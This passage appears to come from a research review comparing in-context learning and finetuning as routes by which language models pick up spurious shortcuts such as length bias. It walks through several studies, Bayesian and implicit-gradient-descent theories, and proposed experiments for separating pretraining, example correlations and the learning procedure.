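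Finetuning usually updates a model's weights with a version of stochastic gradient descent, and networks trained this way tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026), a study of image classifiers, describes shortcut learning as closely related to this simplicity bias. A length rule is simpler than entailment, so finetuning may favour it for that reason alone.

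If both arms get the same examples, the three sources predict different bias scores.

| Source | Zero-shot run | Random run | Biased runs | Prompted and finetuned arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior preference | Not zero | Close to the zero-shot score | Same direction whichever label has the long examples | Same starting point |
| Correlation in the examples | Zero | Near zero on average | Direction reverses when the lengths are reversed | Both shift in the planted direction |
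| Learning procedure | Zero | Near zero on average | Direction follows the examples | Shifts differ in size |

In the invented example from earlier, the planted sets moved the prompted model's bias score by about 0.60 in either direction from the 0.14 it scored with random examples. If the finetuned model also scored 0.14 after random examples, but 0.40 and −0.12 after the same planted sets, its score would have moved by only 0.26 in either direction. The learning procedure would explain the difference between 0.60 and 0.26.

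Pretraining may incline a model to use a feature but not to associate it with either label. A zero-shot run would miss this preference because the bias score would be zero. The shortcut would appear only once the examples linked the feature to a label. Si, Friedman and colleagues measured such preferences with their ambiguous demonstrations.

### Weight updates are not necessary

Schoch and Ji found length bias with in-context learning too, so a model can acquire a shortcut without any weight updates on the task. Pretraining alone can't explain the bias, because demonstrations with reversed lengths reversed it in a finetuned model, and a preference fixed in pretraining would have kept its direction.

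Pretraining still plays a part, since it gives the model its ability to learn from demonstrations. In-context learning and finetuning both pick up the bias, but they may do so in different ways.

### Identical examples through both routes

In the length experiments, in-context learning and finetuning used different examples, so the results can't isolate the effect of the learning procedure. In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B the same examples in the same order with both methods. Each input was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99, and the label was one of two made-up words, "Baz" or "Rud". On a grid of all 10,000 pairs, a straight line separated the labels. The researchers varied the angle of this line and tested the models on the whole grid. They finetuned a fresh copy of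 the model for each number of examples.

The prompted and finetuned models learned at about the same speed and reached similar accuracy, but the finetuned model was more confident and their errors differed. The prompted model tended to divide the pairs along a line at about 45 degrees, which amounts to labelling each pair by which number is larger. Its dividing line was therefore too steep when the true line was at 30 degrees and too shallow when it was at 60. It also tended to extend a label to other pairs that shared a number with a demonstration. Traces of both tendencies remained after 200 examples per label. The finetuned model also did best at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the angles these tendencies favour, but its bias towards 45 degrees was weaker.

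Such a shortcut can be hard to detect from accuracy alone. If the 30-degree line runs through the centre of the grid, a model that only compared the two numbers would still label about 89% of the pairs correctly.

The comparison habit is a prior preference that a zero-shot run would not reveal, because "Baz" and "Rud" mean nothing and the model had no reason to link either word to the larger number before it saw examples. The habit also appeared in Qwen3-8B and two Gemma 3 models. It was weaker when adjectives ranging from "Abysmal" to "Amazing" replaced the numbers. Confavreux and colleagues suggest that the habit reflects general properties of natural language data more than the training of any one model.

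The prompted model also followed patterns in the order of the labels. When the demonstrations strictly alternated between the two labels, the model gave every test pair the label that came next in the sequence in all ten runs, even if the prompt showed that pair with the other label. Longer repeating patterns had less effect or none.

An experimenter might alternate True and False demonstrations to keep either label from dominating the end of the prompt. If the model followed the alternation, it would give every input the same answer, and its bias score would be zero no matter how strong the planted length bias was. The model may be less likely to do this with texts and meaningful labels than with number pairs, but a random order avoids the risk.

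Confavreux and colleagues then compared the model's internal states for different inputs, layer by layer. The early layers looked similar in the finetuned and prompted models. By the middle layers, the finetuned model's states had collapsed into two opposite directions, one for each label, while the prompted model's states stayed more varied and reflected the individual inputs. LoRA reduced the collapse, but the pattern still looked much more like full finetuning than like prompting. The collapse developed while performance was still improving and continued after performance levelled off, so training for too long does not explain it alone.

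The researchers interpret the collapse as a sign that finetuning suppresses features irrelevant to the task. But if length predicts every label in the training data, training gives the model no reason to treat length as irrelevant. The model could just as well keep the length information and suppress the content. The researchers didn't plant a spurious feature, so the experiment can't show which would happen.

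The link between the internal states and the errors is also only correlational, as Confavreux and colleagues point out. They did not alter the internal states to see whether the errors changed.

### Facts and hidden patterns

Lampinen and Chaudhry also compared the two routes using the same information, but they used facts instead of labelled examples. They either finetuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put all or a large part of the set in the prompt. The facts were about fictional people or nonsense words, so the model could not have learned them in pretraining.

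One test used descriptions of fictional celebrities. For one group of celebrities, the training documents always gave the name before the description. The model then had to pick the right name for a description from four options. With the documents in its prompt, it was almost always right. After finetuning, its accuracy was near zero, well below the 25% expected from guessing.

The finetuned model had learned a shortcut. Its training data also included a second group of celebrities whose names sometimes came after their descriptions, and the model always preferred names it had been trained to produce in that position, whatever the description said. A name's position had nothing to do with who the person was, but finetuning turned it into a rule for choosing answers. The prompted model did not pick up this rule from the same kind of sentences.

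The advantage of prompting was smaller on other tests. With nonsense comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", the prompted model was still better than the finetuned one at working out that glon are less dangerous. It was much better at simple logical arguments. In a larger set of 2,200 documents about an invented hierarchy of animals and objects, prompting had a moderate advantage overall, but hardly any on categories with only one fact in the documents.

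When the researchers had a language model write rephrasings, reversals and inferences from the documents and added these to the training set, the finetuned model often matched or beat the prompted one. Finetuning's earlier weakness therefore came from the combination of procedure and data rather than from weight updates as such. The main experiments used only one model, and none of them tested a feature tied to a label, such as length.

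In *Deeper Insights Without Updates*, Yin, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether models notice a hidden pattern that makes a problem easier. In the arithmetic task, one bracket always equals zero, so the model can ignore whatever multiplies it. The other tasks were predicting a program's output, deciding whether two cities are connected, and evaluating logical expressions. The finetuned models trained on 1,600 examples, and the prompted ones got up to 32 demonstrations. The table gives percent accuracy for the three largest models, with the finetuned score first and the prompted score second.

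| Model | Arithmetic | Code | Connections | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 88.2 / 48.2 | 78.7 / 80.9 | 52.5 / 98.0 | 64.1 / 68.3 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 89.3 / 67.9 | 72.0 / 86.8 | 78.8 / 98.0 | 41.7 / 79.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.2 / 76.3 | 72.0 / 82.8 | 72.5 / 90.9 | 54.5 / 74.3 |

Prompting did better than finetuning in all seven models on code, connections and logic. Finetuning did better on arithmetic in four models, including Yi-6B, by 21 to 40 points, although Yin and colleagues describe this advantage as slight and limited to Qwen models.

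The main objection is that the finetuned models may have had too little training. They went through the examples once, in batches of eight, for a total of 200 updates. Yin and colleagues respond that loss and accuracy levelled off after about 100 updates. But the updates were shrinking steadily by then, which also flattens such curves. The curves come from Qwen1.5-1.8B, which finetuning barely improved on three of the four tasks, so the plateau does not show that finetuning had reached its limit.

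Answer format may also have lowered some of the scores. The connections task has only two possible answers, yet several models scored about 20% on it before seeing any examples. Random guessing would score about 50%, so these models probably often gave answers that the scoring did not accept. Demonstrations show the expected format, which may explain part of the advantage of prompting.

Yin and colleagues also tested the models on problems without the hidden pattern, much as a challenge set tests for a shortcut. They report that the prompted models used the pattern where it held and kept their general reasoning ability where it didn't. If this applies to accidental patterns, a prompted model might learn a shortcut more quickly but also drop it more easily when an input contradicts it. With a length bias, though, the model can't detect a contradiction until it has worked out the answer, because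 a long True input looks no different from a long False one.

To explain the difference, the researchers disrupted parts of GPT-Neo 1.3B during the arithmetic task and ranked its attention heads, the components that pass information between words, by their effect on the answer. Finetuning replaced one of the six most important heads, prompts with the hidden pattern replaced five, and prompts without it replaced two. Prompting thus seems to have had a larger effect than 200 finetuning updates on how this small model solved the problem. Confavreux and colleagues found a larger internal change after finetuning than after prompting, but they measured how the model arranges its inputs, not which components it uses.

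### In-context learning as recognising a known task

Theories of how a model uses its demonstrations have different implications for bias. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that the model recognises a task it already knows. A pretraining document usually keeps to one subject and style, so predicting its next word requires working out what kind of document it is, a hidden property they call a latent concept. In their theory, the model infers the concept that the demonstrations share and answers accordingly. They supported the theory with networks trained on a small artificial dataset, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends this kind of theory to large language models.

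If c stands for a concept, the theory can be written as

P(answer | prompt) = Σ over c of P(answer | c, prompt) × P(c | prompt)

Suppose that only two concepts matter, the intended task and the rule "long means False". Bayes' rule gives the odds in favour of the length rule:

odds after the demonstrations = odds before × P(labels | length rule) / P(labels | task)

In a length-biased prompt, both the task and length fit every label. If the model could do the task perfectly, the last fraction would be 1, and no number of demonstrations would shift the model towards length.

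The result changes if the task is hard for the model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model's version of the task gives each correct label a probability of 0.80, while the length rule gives each one 0.95. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds of the length rule by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. If the rule's probability starts at 1%, it rises to about 4% after 8 demonstrations, 14% after 16 and 71% after 32.

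This version of the theory fits the finding that length bias typically grew with the number of demonstrations. It also predicts more bias on tasks that are harder for the model, which an experimenter could test by adding the same length gap to an easy task and a hard one. Finally, it predicts that models will pick up features they often used in pretraining, such as comparisons between numbers, more readily than unfamiliar ones.

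Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, provide the best-known evidence for recognition. They replaced the labels in 16 demonstrations with random ones and tested six models, each with two prompting methods, on up to 26 datasets. Performance typically fell by no more than 5 points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple-choice tasks. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text usually lowered performance more, by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues conclude that the demonstrations mainly convey the possible labels, the kind of input and the format, and that the model may take the task from pretraining.

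The length results rule out the strong version of this claim, that a model ignores which label goes with which input. Such a model could not learn that long inputs are False, so a planted bias would be harmless. The number pairs also rule it out, because no model could know from pretraining which side of a line is "Baz".

The two findings are compatible if models rely on what they already know when the labels follow no pattern. Length-biased examples do have a pattern, so the model can learn to predict the label from length instead of doing the task. The small averages also hide some large effects. GPT-J lost nearly 14 points with random labels on one set of financial texts, and nearly 10 points on average across five classification datasets when every label was wrong. Min and colleagues also cite a later study by Kim and colleagues, which found that systematically wrong labels substantially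 lower classification performance.

### In-context learning as an implicit weight update

A second group of theories treats in-context learning as a hidden form of finetuning. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on simple regression tasks. For a linear model that predicts y as Wx, one step of gradient descent on N examples changes the weights by

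ΔW = −(η/N) Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

where η sets the size of the step. The researchers worked out how a simplified transformer layer could produce the same prediction from examples in its input, without changing any weights. They then found strong evidence that transformers trained on such tasks arrive at this solution.

A learner of this kind would pick up a length bias. If False and long are coded as 1, and True and short as −1, one step from W = 0 gives each feature a weight equal to η times the average product of the feature and the label. In a prompt where all the long examples are False and all the short ones True, this average is 1 for length. It is 0.75 for a task cue that points to the right label in 14 of 16 demonstrations, so length gets more weight. With random examples, the average for length would be close to zero. The theory therefore predicts that identical examples will produce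 similar biases in in-context learning and finetuning.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derive a more general result. A transformer layer combines information from different words through attention, then processes the result with a small network whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention output for the test input alone, and a′ the output when demonstrations precede it. Now define

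ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / (aᵀa)

Applying the changed weights to the test input alone gives

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a′ − a) = Wa′

The original weights give exactly this output when the demonstrations are in the prompt. The update has rank one, like a LoRA update with r = 1, but the model never computes it. Dherin and colleagues extended the result to many layers and checked it on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, where the two calculations agreed to about one part in a million. In the same type of task, the implicit updates also pointed in much the same direction as those from actual finetuning.

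This weakens the argument that prompting avoids bias because the weights stay frozen. For any length-biased prompt and test input, some small weight change would have produced the same biased answer. But the equation holds for every prompt, including meaningless text, and even for an untrained network, so it can't be used to predict which prompts will lead a model to learn a shortcut. The weight change also depends on the test input, whereas finetuning applies the same change to all inputs.

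*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) argues that the earlier theories do not describe real language models. The transformers in those studies were trained on sequences of regression examples, not on ordinary text. The theoretical constructions also need some weight matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, and the matrices in LLaMA-7B have far fewer.

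Another argument is that prompted models are sensitive to the order of the examples, while gradient descent that averages over all the examples gives the same result in any order. Shen and colleagues measured this sensitivity in LLaMA-7B with 10 orderings of eight news articles. Prompting was also more sensitive than two common variants of gradient descent that can depend on order. This objection does not affect Dherin and colleagues' equation, because reordering the demonstrations changes a′ and therefore the update.

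Shen and colleagues also finetuned LLaMA-7B on the same one to eight examples used as demonstrations, and compared the ten most likely next words under prompting and finetuning. The lists from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders overlapped more with each other than either did with the finetuned model's list. This comparison is less convincing because finetuning on eight examples worked badly, with 49% accuracy on SST-2. The lists from two models finetuned with different settings also tended to differ, so a low overlap does not necessarily mean that the model learns differently from prompting and finetuning.

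The number-pair experiment is a better test because finetuning and in-context learning taught the task equally well but still led to different errors. Confavreux and colleagues think their results are best explained by in-context learning drawing on habits from pretraining, rather than performing literal gradient descent. Ghosh and colleagues likewise found that the two methods became less alike as models mastered an artificial language. How strongly a model picks up a bias through finetuning is therefore a poor guide to how strongly it will do so through prompting, so an experimenter has to measure both.

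### Separating pretraining from finetuning

None of these experiments varies pretraining while holding everything else fixed. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, came closer with a method they call cross-tuning. They used LoRA to finetune each of two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two large sets of instructions and answers, with three random seeds (starting points for the random choices in training).

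One study measured 32 cognitive biases known from human psychology, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a later estimate. Each score compares a model's answers with and without the biasing element and runs from −1 to 1.

The researchers then asked whether the patterns of bias grouped better by pretrained model or by finetuning data. They used the silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups are compact and well separated and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.104 for grouping by pretrained model, 0.028 by finetuning data and 0.014 for random groups. Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fully finetuned showed the same pattern. Pretraining therefore influenced the biases more than the finetuning data did, but a score of 0.104 means the groups overlapped considerably. OLMo and T5 also differ in design, so "pretraining" here includes more than the text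 they learned from.

Some of these biases barely showed before finetuning. On a test of whether the believability of a conclusion affects judgements of valid arguments, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03. After finetuning on their original data, they scored −0.32 and 0.50. When the researchers swapped the datasets, most of the OLMo models stayed negative and most of the T5 models stayed positive. The direction of the bias therefore depended mostly on the pretrained model, although a test before finetuning would have suggested that the bias came entirely from the finetuning data.

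This is compatible with the length results. Every example in the length experiments supported the same rule. The instruction data had no planted correlation, so differences from pretraining could have more influence there.

Finetuning can also leave a pretraining bias in place. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) finetuned Qwen2.5-3B on two reasoning datasets. On the dataset with stronger pretraining biases, ordinary finetuning failed on test problems that contradicted common sense or used nonsense statements.

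There is also evidence that finetuning adds shortcuts. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) subtracted a model's original weights from its finetuned weights and split the difference into rank-one pieces, ordered by size. Removing the smaller pieces reduced reliance on shortcuts while mostly preserving accuracy. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, the accuracy gap linked to the spurious feature shrank by up to a factor of five, and overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. Because the original weights stayed the same, at least part of the shortcut must have depended on the finetuning update.

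Training with LoRA at the same rank did not explain the improvement, so a low rank during training does not substitute for removing these pieces afterwards. Sun and Troitskii call their evidence preliminary, and it covers three models and four datasets.

Cross-tuning could also separate the three sources of a length bias. The experiment would use two pretrained models and two example sets with opposite length patterns, with both in-context learning and finetuning, for a total of eight combinations. If the bias changes direction with the example set, it comes from the correlation in the examples. If it keeps its direction within each pretrained model, it comes from pretraining. Any difference between in-context learning and finetuning, with the same model and examples, comes from the learning procedure. Schoch and Ji already had five pretrained models and the reversed example sets, so the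 main missing step is to use identical examples for both methods.
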